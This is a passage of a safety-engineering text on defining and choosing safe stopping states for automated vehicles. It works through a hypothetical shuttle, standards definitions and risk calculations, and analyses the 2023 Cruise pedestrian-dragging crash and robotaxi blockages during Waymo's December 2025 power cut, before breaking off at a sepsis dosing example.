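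The method is more useful for hazards that the shuttle recognises. Suppose a person is inside the stopping distance and the shuttle is about to cross the tram line. H-1 is active and H-2 is inactive. If the shuttle brakes and stops on the rails, H-1 is mitigated but H-2 becomes active. Because the new state is better for one hazard and worse for the other, neither state ranks above the other, and braking counts as neither a mitigation nor an endangerment. Gleirscher and Kugele let engineers add probabilities, costs and severities to the structure to compare such states. To decide where the shuttle should stop, its team would have to estimate how likely a tram is to arrive before the shuttle can move again, and how badly a collision could injure the passengers.

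## Choosing and specifying the safe state

If the shuttle shouldn't stop on the tram line, its team has to say where it should stop instead and show that the risk there is acceptable. This requires a definition of the safe state and a way to compare possible stopping places. The standards for road vehicles give different definitions.

### Rival definitions

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) compares the main definitions of a safe state. ISO 26262 defines it as an operating mode without unreasonable risk that a system enters after a failure. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 equated the safe state with the minimal risk condition, a vehicle state meant to reduce the risk of harm when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on automated driving, distinguishes the two. It defines a safe state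 as an operating mode that is "reasonably safe", and a minimal risk condition as the state the vehicle reaches through its emergency manoeuvre. That state may still be too dangerous to count as safe.

Reschka and Maurer add that an automated vehicle must maintain a safe state even when nothing has failed. Stolte and colleagues generalise the definition of a safe state to any state without unreasonable risk. They leave out the term "operating mode" because the standards explain it poorly. Their definition also applies to a single part, such as a steering motor, whereas the ISO/TR 4804 definition applies only to a whole vehicle.

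| Definition | Shuttle drives normally on a clear street | Shuttle stands on the tram line after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Outside the definition, since nothing has failed | Not a safe state if the risk is unreasonable |
| ISO 21448, 2021 draft | Not a safe state, since the trip can continue | A safe state if the shuttle stopped there to reduce risk |
| ISO/TR 4804; Stolte and colleagues | A safe state | Possibly a minimal risk condition, but not a safe state |

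The requirement "after a detector fault, the shuttle must reach a safe state" would permit a stop on the rails under the draft's wording. With the other definitions, the team would have to show that the risk of the shuttle staying there is reasonable.

A definition of the safe state that covers normal driving also suits a learned detector better, because the detector's misses can take the shuttle out of that state without any failure.

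### What a minimal risk condition promises

The most widely used definition of the minimal risk condition comes from SAE J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the current definition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Despite the name, this definition requires the condition to reduce risk but not to minimize it.

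BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) gives two versions of a British definition. The January version described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", but by June the condition only had to "reduce the risk of a crash". FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), a European glossary entry, uses nearly the same words as the June version. The Nevada Administrative Code (2023) is closer to the idea of a safe state because it requires "a reasonably safe state", which may be a complete stop but doesn't have to be.

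Stopping on the tram line can meet the weaker definitions, because a shuttle that can no longer detect its surroundings is less likely to hit someone standing still. The danger from trams comes later. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) accepts that slowing or stopping lowers the immediate crash risk but still calls for rethinking minimal risk conditions.

The definitions also leave open which limits count in determining the minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the *attainable* minimal risk condition from the *expected* one. The attainable condition is the one the vehicle can reach given the limits of its automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected condition is defined the same way, but without the limits of the automated driving system.

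Suppose the road has an empty shoulder, but the shuttle's detector cannot detect that it is empty because its training images contain few shoulders. The attainable condition is a stop in the lane, and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. If the team aims only for the attainable condition, a worse detector makes the target easier to meet. The expected condition is a better basis for requirements because it gives the team a reason to collect images of shoulders.

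### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted common rules for automated driving (S&P Global, *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the rules include UN Regulation No. 185. They use the term "mitigated risk condition". One of the last amendments to the draft replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

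"Minimal" literally means that no other reachable condition carries less risk, while "mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. Developers can defend the weaker claim more easily because they cannot compare every place where the vehicle might have stopped. Neither word implies that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The regulation covers when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is, according to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under this guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

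In an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE, the engineering association behind J3016, interprets the regulation as neither requiring manufacturers to report a vehicle that achieved the condition in an unsafe place nor defining such a place. Another SAE proposal from the same month, also on GlobalAutoRegs, states that a vehicle that has left its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. If both readings are right, developers have to aim for a safe location, define it themselves and justify the definition in the safety case that the UN rules require.

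According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory standard for automated driving, published in July 2026, still uses the older idea of a "minimum risk condition". A manufacturer that sells in several markets would do better to write down the state it wants, such as "standing on the shoulder with the parking brake on", than to rely on any standard's term for it.

### What a system can still do after a fault

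Some faults leave the shuttle able to drive to a good place, and others do not. Stolte and colleagues classify what a system can do after a fault with a function *o*(*f*), where *f* is the set of faults present:

- *o*(*f*) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function.
- *o*(*f*) = 0 if the system is in a safe state but no longer provides its function.
- *o*(*f*) = −1 otherwise.

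Where *o*(*f*) = 1, they also compare the available performance with the nominal performance, which is the performance expected of a system without faults. This gives five classes:

| Class | Faults present? | *o*(*f*) | Performance | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | 1 | Nominal or better | Everything works |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | Nominal or better | One of two power supplies fails, and the other is sufficient |
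| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | Below nominal | The lidar loses range, and the shuttle continues at 15 km/h |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | Function has ceased | The camera fails, and the shuttle parks in a bus bay |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | Irrelevant | The camera fails, and the shuttle stops on the tram line |

Their main example is a steer-by-wire system, in which two electric motors, A and B, turn the wheels without a mechanical link to a steering wheel. Suppose the vehicle needs up to 100 units of steering torque and a fault makes motor A stop producing torque. If motor B can supply 100 units alone, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply only 60, the steering is fail-degraded, provided that 60 units are enough to drive safely. They might be enough if, for instance, the vehicle no longer turns its wheels while standing still.

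In both cases motor A is fail-safe. It has stopped working without causing harm, but only because motor B can take over. If motor A jammed instead, it might prevent B from steering, and the same system could be fail-unsafe. A team therefore cannot establish that a component's "off" state is safe by looking at the component alone.

Stolte and colleagues found that engineers use "fail-operational" in conflicting ways. Some mean that the system keeps working at full function, while others mean that it only keeps a core function going until the vehicle has stopped. A team that orders fail-operational brakes should specify which it needs.

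The classes apply to combinations of faults rather than to whole systems. Twenty possible faults give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Car makers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which leaves 20 cases to examine. But a common cause such as mud impairs two components at once, so the team should add such combinations.

The notation leaves out the shuttle's situation, which can affect whether a failure is safe. The same camera failure *f* is fail-safe beside a bus bay but fail-unsafe on the tram line. The team could write *o*(*f*, *x*), where *x* is the shuttle's situation, and work out the value for each part of the route.

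A learned component creates a larger problem. Stolte and colleagues assume that the specification is sufficient, that the developers have fully considered the technology's limits, and that a system without faults can always maintain a safe state. When both detectors miss the woman at the crossing without any fault, *f* is empty, and the shuttle counts as operational while it drives towards her. By their definition, the shuttle is not in a safe state, because the risk is unreasonable, but their five classes do not capture this. They planned to extend the taxonomy to such cases. Until then, a fault table that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every combination does not show that the detector works well enough.

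### Comparing candidate states

The shuttle's team can choose a safe state in four steps:

1. List the candidate states, including continued driving at a lower speed.
2. Estimate the risk of reaching each state, staying in it and leaving it.
3. Add up these risks for the expected recovery time, and rank the candidates.
4. Compare the best candidate with the highest acceptable risk. If no candidate is acceptable, restrict operation so that the shuttle does not have to stop there.

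On the hospital road, the shuttle can either stop in its lane or cross a cycle lane to reach the shoulder. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping in the lane carries a 1 in a million risk of an injury, and that each minute there adds 2 in a million because a driver may run into the shuttle. Crossing the cycle lane carries a risk of 10 in a million, but each minute on the shoulder adds only 0.1 in a million. If recovery takes *T* minutes, the risks in millionths are

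lane: 1 + 2*T*

shoulder: 10 + 0.1*T*

The two are equal when 1.9*T* = 9, so *T* is about 4.7 minutes. Stopping in the lane is better only if the shuttle can leave sooner than that. Pulling over can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

These figures omit the risk of driving away after the stop. Moving off from the lane might add 0.5 in a million. From the shoulder, the shuttle has to cross the cycle lane again and merge into traffic, which might add 3 in a million. Including these risks raises the break-even time to 11.5/1.9, or about 6.1 minutes.

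Recovery times also vary. Suppose a remote operator resolves nine out of ten stops in 2 minutes, and the tenth needs a technician and takes an hour. The average is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 minutes

At this average, stopping in the lane carries a risk of 17.1 in a million per stop, compared with 13.8 in a million on the shoulder. The shoulder is better overall, although 90% of stops end well before the break-even time. A team that used the typical recovery time of 2 minutes would choose the lane, because it would ignore the rare long stops that contribute most of the risk of stopping in the lane.

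Using the lane for short stops and the shoulder for long ones would reduce the average risk further, to about 6.9 in a million. This requires the software to diagnose reliably whether a stop is short or long. If it classified every long stop as short, the shuttle would always stop in the lane, and the risk would return to 17.1 in a million.

With two more candidates, the ranking could look like this:

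| Candidate | Reaching it | Each minute there | Leaving it | Total for 7.8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus bay, reached at 10 km/h | 6 | 0.05 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Shoulder | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 13.8 |
| Lane | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 17.1 |
| Tram line | 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 391.5 |

*All figures are injuries per million stops.*

The ranking does not show which candidates are acceptable. According to *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging this by taking into account how often the vehicle performs the manoeuvre, how risky the resulting position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation.

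Suppose the team accepts one stop-related injury per million operating hours. If the shuttle makes such a stop once every 20 hours, the injury risk per stop can be at most 20 in a million. The bus bay, the shoulder and the lane all meet this limit. If a retrained detector then gives more false alarms and the shuttle stops every 5 hours, the limit falls to 5 in a million. Even the bus bay exceeds that limit, although stopping there is no more dangerous than before. The team therefore has to recheck its choice of safe state whenever retraining changes how often the shuttle stops.

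Every injury counts equally in the totals. A full comparison would weight the outcomes by severity and include other losses, such as a delayed ambulance.

### An order of preference

The system may be unable to reach the best candidate for a safe state. Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because an automated driving system can degrade in many ways. They also link these conditions to the operational design domain (ODD). A safety case can limit its claims to the ODD only if the vehicle has a way to avoid operating outside it, and a minimal risk condition provides one.

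For the shuttle, the hierarchy could depend on what still works:

| What still works | Condition to aim for |
|---|---|
| Lidar, steering, drive and brakes | The next bus bay at 10 km/h, or the shoulder if the bay is too far |
| Steering and brakes, but neither detector | A stop in the lane, since the shuttle cannot check the cycle lane |
| Brakes only | A stop in the lane, as straight as the road allows |

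Conditions can also change on the way to the shoulder. A cyclist may block the route, or the lidar may fail after the shuttle has started to pull over. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the ISO 23793 standard, classifies minimal risk manoeuvres and gives basic principles for choosing between them. According to iTeh Standards, it distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on a road shoulder and states which changes between types it allows. The shuttle's team needs similar rules, including one for when to stop at once instead of continuing to the shoulder.

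Designers also choose whether the normal driving software or a separate system carries out the stop. ISO 23793-1 assigns the stop to the automated driving system. Stolte and colleagues describe a separate system, Safe Halt, from a German research project. While the normal software is working, it continually prepares an emergency path and a maximum speed for each point along that path. If the software fails, Safe Halt follows the latest path and uses its own obstacle detection to adjust the speed.

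In their notation, the normal software can then have *o*(*f*) = −1 while the vehicle as a whole has *o*(*f*) = 0. This suits a vehicle with learned perception, because the emergency stop does not require the normal software to still be working. But that software supplies the path. If it has misread the road, Safe Halt may avoid every obstacle and still stop the vehicle on a tram line. Stolte and colleagues assume that the vehicle is in a safe state at the end of the path and leave the proof to further research.

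### Places where no stop is acceptable

On the tram line, a typical fallback stop carries a risk of 391.5 in a million, far above the limit of 20. Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting the ODD in such cases to exclude areas where the vehicle's emergency manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable state, even if the vehicle can drive through them. Alternatively, it could continue in a limited way until it reaches a better place to stop.

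The shuttle's team could combine the two ideas. Suppose the shuttle is 5 m long and the crossing is 6 m wide. The shuttle then has to travel 11 m to clear the rails, which takes about 4 seconds at 10 km/h. The team could set two rules:

- The shuttle enters the crossing only if there is room for it on the far side.
- If a fault occurs on the crossing, the fallback function drives on until the shuttle has cleared the rails, unless the lidar detects something in the path.

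The second rule requires steering, drive and lidar to keep working for 4 seconds after any fault the team has decided to cover. If the team cannot show that these systems will do so, it should remove the crossing from the ODD. The shuttle could then no longer run the full loop, which might cause H-4 (the shuttle does not run while the clinics are open).

The shuttle must still brake for a person in front of it, even if that means stopping on the rails. At a risk of 50 in a million per minute, it can stand there for an average of about 22 seconds before reaching the limit. That is enough time for most people to walk out of the way, but not for a remote operator to answer a call, understand the situation and move the shuttle. A brief wait on the tram line is therefore acceptable, but a fallback stop that ends there is not.

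### Leaving the standstill

Rules and research on automated vehicles usually don't cover what happens after the vehicle has stopped. Kröger and Brettin examine this stage, in which what they call a "remote intervention operator" has to choose between leaving the vehicle where it is, returning it to traffic, and letting it limp to a better place.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as quoted by Kröger and Brettin, allows a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after the vehicle's own checks, the operator or both have confirmed that the cause is no longer present. They also report that ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes operation. German rules let the operator approve or select a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a vehicle that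 cannot leave by itself. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for removing a vehicle whose fault remains.

The European condition is easy to apply to a flat battery but awkward to apply to a learned detector. Suppose the fallback function stops the shuttle because the camera reports a person and the lidar does not, and the "person" is the runner on the tram shelter poster. The camera passes every self-check because nothing is broken. The operator can see that the path is clear, but the poster and the detector's weakness remain, so the rule, taken literally, would keep the shuttle where it is. The team needs a procedure for this case, such as letting the operator guide the shuttle past the poster at walking pace.

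Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, sorted into failures, limits of the ODD, and events that the designers did not expect or consider. For five of these reasons, they drew scenario trees in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. Each tree starts with a cause and branches at yes-or-no questions, such as whether an element still works. In most of the cases they examined, the vehicle could reach its minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went beyond its design. Many of the sequences ended with a temporary return to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system.

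These trees have no probabilities, and five causes are a small sample, so they show what can happen but not how often. They also concern private cars, and Kröger and Brettin acknowledge that a fleet raises further problems, since a road shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles.

Moving the vehicle can make matters worse. The connection to the operator may drop during the move, a damaged vehicle may swerve into another lane, and other drivers who have got used to the stationary vehicle may not expect it to move. The operator may also have been idle for a long time or be supervising several vehicles. Kröger and Brettin conclude that errors are likely, although experience may reduce them. In some cases, both staying put and moving carry an unacceptable risk.

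The shuttle's figures give the operator a rule for some of these decisions. Suppose the shuttle is standing in its lane and moving it to the shoulder would again carry a risk of 10 in a million. If recovery will take another *r* minutes, the remaining risk is

stay in the lane: 2*r* + 0.5

move to the shoulder: 10 + 0.1*r* + 3

With 5 minutes left, staying is better, at 10.5 against 13.5 for moving. If the operator learns that a technician will need an hour, moving is much better, at 19 against 120.5 for staying. Only the remaining time matters, so a shuttle that has already stood in the lane for 10 minutes should stay there if it can leave in one more. A rule such as "move to the shoulder after 6 minutes" would often move it at the wrong time.

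### Remote driving within the limits of a safe stop

An operator who drives the shuttle remotely depends on a radio connection. Brettin and colleagues consider a vehicle that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain (ODD) and calls an operator for help. If the connection fails there, the operator can no longer control the vehicle, and the automated driving system may be unable to stop the vehicle properly because the system was not designed to operate outside the ODD.

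Developers usually decide where to allow remote driving by measuring network quality. Brettin and colleagues object that developers cannot guarantee the connection, because it depends on antennas and network traffic outside their control. From an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers concluded that braking in a straight line as soon as the connection drops can also be unsafe. They simulated an urban road with another vehicle following behind, and varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time.

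They therefore propose to define the ODD for both automated and remote driving by the vehicle's ability to reach an adequate minimal risk condition. A dedicated onboard system would stop the vehicle without the operator. Remote driving would be possible only where this system works, so the safety argument would depend on the vehicle's ability to stop rather than on the connection to the operator.

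Suppose the operator drives the shuttle at 10 km/h and the shuttle needs one second to recognise that the connection has failed. It travels 2.8 m in that second and needs another 2.7 m to stop. The operator may therefore drive only where the on-board system can confirm a clear path of at least 5.5 m that does not end on the tram line or in front of the ambulance entrance.

The proposal's drawback is that the stopping system must work in places that the automated system cannot handle, because operators are most useful there. Still, finding a few clear metres among roadworks is easier than finding a way through them. Brettin and colleagues give a worked example, not a road trial, so it remains unclear how much of the area where operators are useful would still be available under the restriction.

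### Writing the specification

"Stop in a safe place" is not a requirement that anyone can test. The team has to replace it with conditions that a person or an instrument can check. For the shuttle's stop on the shoulder, these could be:

| Part of the specification | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The camera reports a fault, or the detectors disagree for more than 3 s |
| Excluded places | Anywhere within 15 m of the tram line or the ambulance entrance |
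| Physical state | Speed zero, parking brake and hazard lights on, all of the vehicle at least 0.5 m outside the lane |
| Notification | The operator receives the position and camera images within 10 s |
| If the shoulder is out of reach | Stop in the lane, outside the excluded places |
| Departure | The operator confirms that the path is clear and that the cause has gone or the shuttle can safely pass it |

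The team should then check whether the shuttle can still do what each row requires after that row's trigger occurs. The notification requires camera images, but a camera fault is one of the triggers, so the operator may receive a black picture when the shuttle needs help. A separate, inexpensive camera for the operator would solve this. The shuttle also needs to determine its distance from the lane with the lidar or a stored map, since it may be stopping because the learned camera detector is unreliable.

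## Accidents and blockages caused by the fallback stop

A specification like the shuttle's covers only the situations its writers thought of. Two robotaxi companies in San Francisco had rules for what a vehicle should do when it could not simply drive on. One company's robotaxi still dragged a woman along the road because it moved off after stopping, and the other company's robotaxis delayed an ambulance and fire crews by standing still.

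### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis. After the accident, it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' timelines. At the start, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

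| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The light for cars is green. A woman steps onto the crossing beyond the junction, and the robotaxi accelerates towards it at 9 km/h |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi has reached 22 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi commands braking and steering |
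| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi comes to a standstill with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect while it is still moving |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The robotaxi had accelerated while the woman was in its lane because a learned component predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. The robotaxi then tracked her and the Nissan on paths that could meet, but its software did not account for a collision between them. Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact.

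After the impact, much of her body was too close to the vehicle for the lidar to detect. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as part of a person.

According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the robotaxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had classified the collision as a side impact. A map error contributed to this, as the software did not register that the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over from that lane would have gained little even if nobody had been under the vehicle.

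The dragging could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended early because a wheel spun against the woman's legs and the vehicle detected a problem with its own movement. The software still had not recognised that a person was under the car.

### The condition that was missing

Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), this software chose between pulling over and remaining stationary based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it appeared to be.

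So Cruise's engineers knew that pulling over was not always right. But their definition of the safer state did not require the vehicle to locate the pedestrian before moving. The robotaxi last classified the woman correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. It then lost track of her, and the software in effect treated the path as clear.

Cruise reported that with its updated software the robotaxi would have stayed stationary in this accident. The company described the fix only as an update to collision detection, so it is unclear how the vehicle would have behaved after a different misclassification. Koopman recommends a stricter rule, that a vehicle should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous. After a collision, Koopman also recommends that the vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance.

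In the invented shuttle example, standing in the lane carries an injury risk of 2 in a million per minute, so waiting 30 seconds for an operator adds a risk of 1 in a million. Moving off at once avoids that risk but injures anyone trapped underneath. Waiting is therefore safer unless the chance that somebody is there is below 1 in a million. If the crash scene made the lane 100 times as dangerous, the threshold would rise to 1 in 10,000. Even then, a vehicle that has just hit something it cannot identify could hardly establish that the chance is so low.

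The shuttle's specification in the previous section has the same gap as Cruise's. It requires the shuttle to move to the shoulder when the detectors disagree for more than 3 seconds, and a person lying half under the bumper could well make them disagree. The team should add a rule, overriding all others, that the shuttle stays where it is after any contact until someone has confirmed that nobody is under it or touching it.

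### Waymo's vehicles in the power cut of December 2025

A vehicle that stays stopped can also cause harm. Cruise's robotaxis had already drawn criticism in San Francisco for blocking traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests this criticism may have encouraged the company to make its vehicles clear the road quickly, though the investigations did not establish that.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a vehicle also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits until it gets an answer.

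Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, and some vehicles stood at dark junctions while they waited. The city's account comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which was also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

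| | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 829 vehicles in the area; 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | 42 separate incidents reported, against 6 on the Saturday before |
| Vehicles moved by first responders | Two cases known to the company | At least four incidents |
| Effect on emergency services | No estimate | An ambulance delayed by 40 minutes; vehicles in the way of crews at two fires |
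| Getting help | Longer response times than usual | 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, 2 hours 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold |
| Timing | Ride service suspended at about 5:55 p.m. | Most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. |

Waymo reported that over 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of vehicles that staff or first responders had to retrieve at 63 or more. Suspending the ride service did not clear the vehicles off the streets (last row of the table).

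Many of these vehicles were working normally and waiting for an answer, so not all of the stops were fallback stops in the strict sense. But a robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance is in the kind of state H-2 describes, whatever the reason.

Waiting for a remote assistant may be a reasonable rule for one vehicle, but in a fleet each vehicle's wait depends on how many others are requesting help. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 robotaxis share 20 assistants. Each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day each vehicle requests help once every two hours of driving, which makes about 7 requests a minute, and vehicles rarely have to wait.

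In a power cut each vehicle asks after every 10 minutes of driving. All 800 together would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can answer, so the queue grows until only 400 vehicles are still driving. The other 400 are standing still, and each waits

400 / 40 = 10 minutes

If the company doubles its fleet to 1,600 vehicles without hiring more assistants, still only 400 are driving. The other 1,200 are stopped for 30 minutes each.

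Something like this seems to have happened. Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote assistants treat each vehicle separately.

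Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but the requests presumably prevented some mistakes at junctions, so Waymo needs to show that its vehicles make few enough mistakes with fewer requests.

### Further cases in 2026

According to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*, a Waymo vehicle stood across a road in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026 and temporarily blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting. A police officer moved it. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

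Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) counts at least six emergencies over several months in which police or firefighters had to move Waymo vehicles, but describes only one in any detail. In August 2025, a vehicle got stuck in slow traffic near a fire on a motorway, and remote assistance could not get it moving. A highway patrol officer took it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call.

In July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. NHTSA (2026) did not say how many incidents there were, but described vehicles that blocked ambulances, drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and flashing lights. It called these failures a functional insufficiency, as in ISO 21448, and said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

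In the letter, NHTSA named no company and demanded solutions by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. Texas had already responded to such incidents with new rules requiring operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

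On 14 September, a hotel guest in Austin filmed an empty Waymo vehicle blocking a fire engine trying to turn into the hotel's driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*. Such blockages were evidently still happening, though one video cannot show whether they had become rarer.

### What the incidents leave unknown

One accident is enough to prove that a definition was incomplete. Cruise's rule was incomplete because it allowed a vehicle to move with a person underneath, regardless of how many other pull-overs were uneventful. However, the incidents are poor evidence of how often fallback stops do harm, because hardly anyone reports a stop that went well.

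Suppose 10 of 10,000 fallback stops do harm. If the public hears about 9 of those 10, but only about 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones, there will be about 19 reports. Nearly half of the reports will describe harm, although only 0.1% of the stops caused any.

The data from the power cut are unusually good, but they do not give a rate of stops per dark signal crossed. Waymo cautions that the 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in congested traffic. It also reported that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the first number by the second would not give the rate, because many stops took place elsewhere and one vehicle could stop several times. SFCTA's summary refers to "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, though Waymo had only 829 in the area.

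The city's count, by contrast, is incomplete. The city recorded one incident for every 38 of Waymo's stops, and its staff acknowledge that they were too busy to write everything down.

Better data exist because operators in California must report stops of two minutes or more to the Public Utilities Commission, but Waymo claims confidentiality for these reports. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company also refused to release its figures for the power cut, citing trade secrets. Waymo published them three weeks later. San Francisco still does not know where the stops were or how long each lasted, so it cannot tell whether a stop was harmless or blocked an ambulance route.

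Reports can also leave out the harm. Koopman notes that Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Anyone who relied on them would have concluded that the robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators.

Cruise calculated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury caused by its pull-over could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 vehicles drove an assumed 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between about five such collisions a year and one every two years. The range is wide and covers only this defect, and Cruise was assessing its own product.

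NHTSA could not test the estimate on the road. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed its investigation after the recall, when Cruise had ceased operations.

### Signs that a reviewer could have found beforehand

An STPA of the command "pull over" would not have required anyone to predict this accident, because "a person is under the vehicle" is an obvious unsafe context, however the person got there. Cruise employees used the phrase "insane hypothetical" and called it unrealistic to expect the vehicle to track a pedestrian through an accident like this one.

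| Gap | Sign before the event | Question for the developers |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle could move without knowing where a pedestrian was | The lidar had blind areas close to the vehicle and under it | Which sensor confirms that nobody is underneath? |
| Help came too late to prevent the movement | The vehicle could move off 0.05 s after stopping, while a remote connection took seconds | Can anyone intervene before it moves? |
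| Vehicles waited for confirmation in a growing queue | Waymo had set the rule for a smaller fleet, and one power cut affects many vehicles at once | What does a vehicle do if nobody answers within two minutes? |
| Vehicles stood in the way of emergency crews | San Francisco's responders had complained since at least 2023 | Who moves the vehicle, and how fast, when an ambulance needs the road? |

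Some of the warning signs were hard to overlook, although hindsight makes them easier to pick out from the many that led nowhere. On 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

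## Systems for which stopping is not safe

The shuttle can usually reach a bus bay or a road shoulder, where it can stand for a while at little risk. Stopping is not safe for some other systems. A patient's blood pressure can keep dropping after the software that advises on it shuts down, and a drone falls on whatever is below if its motors stop. A drone over a busy street therefore cannot be fail-safe, and its designers need a safe state in which it keeps flying until it can land.

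### Dosing advice for sepsis

Doctors treat sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician is a research system that suggests doses of both. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. For each four-hour block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days.

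Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to this system. They had neither an agreed standard of treatment nor a realistic simulator in which to look for the limits of safe dosing. They therefore used the literature and the opinions of expert clinicians, who refined the hazards over several rounds. Too little or too much of each treatment gave four scenarios:

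| | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
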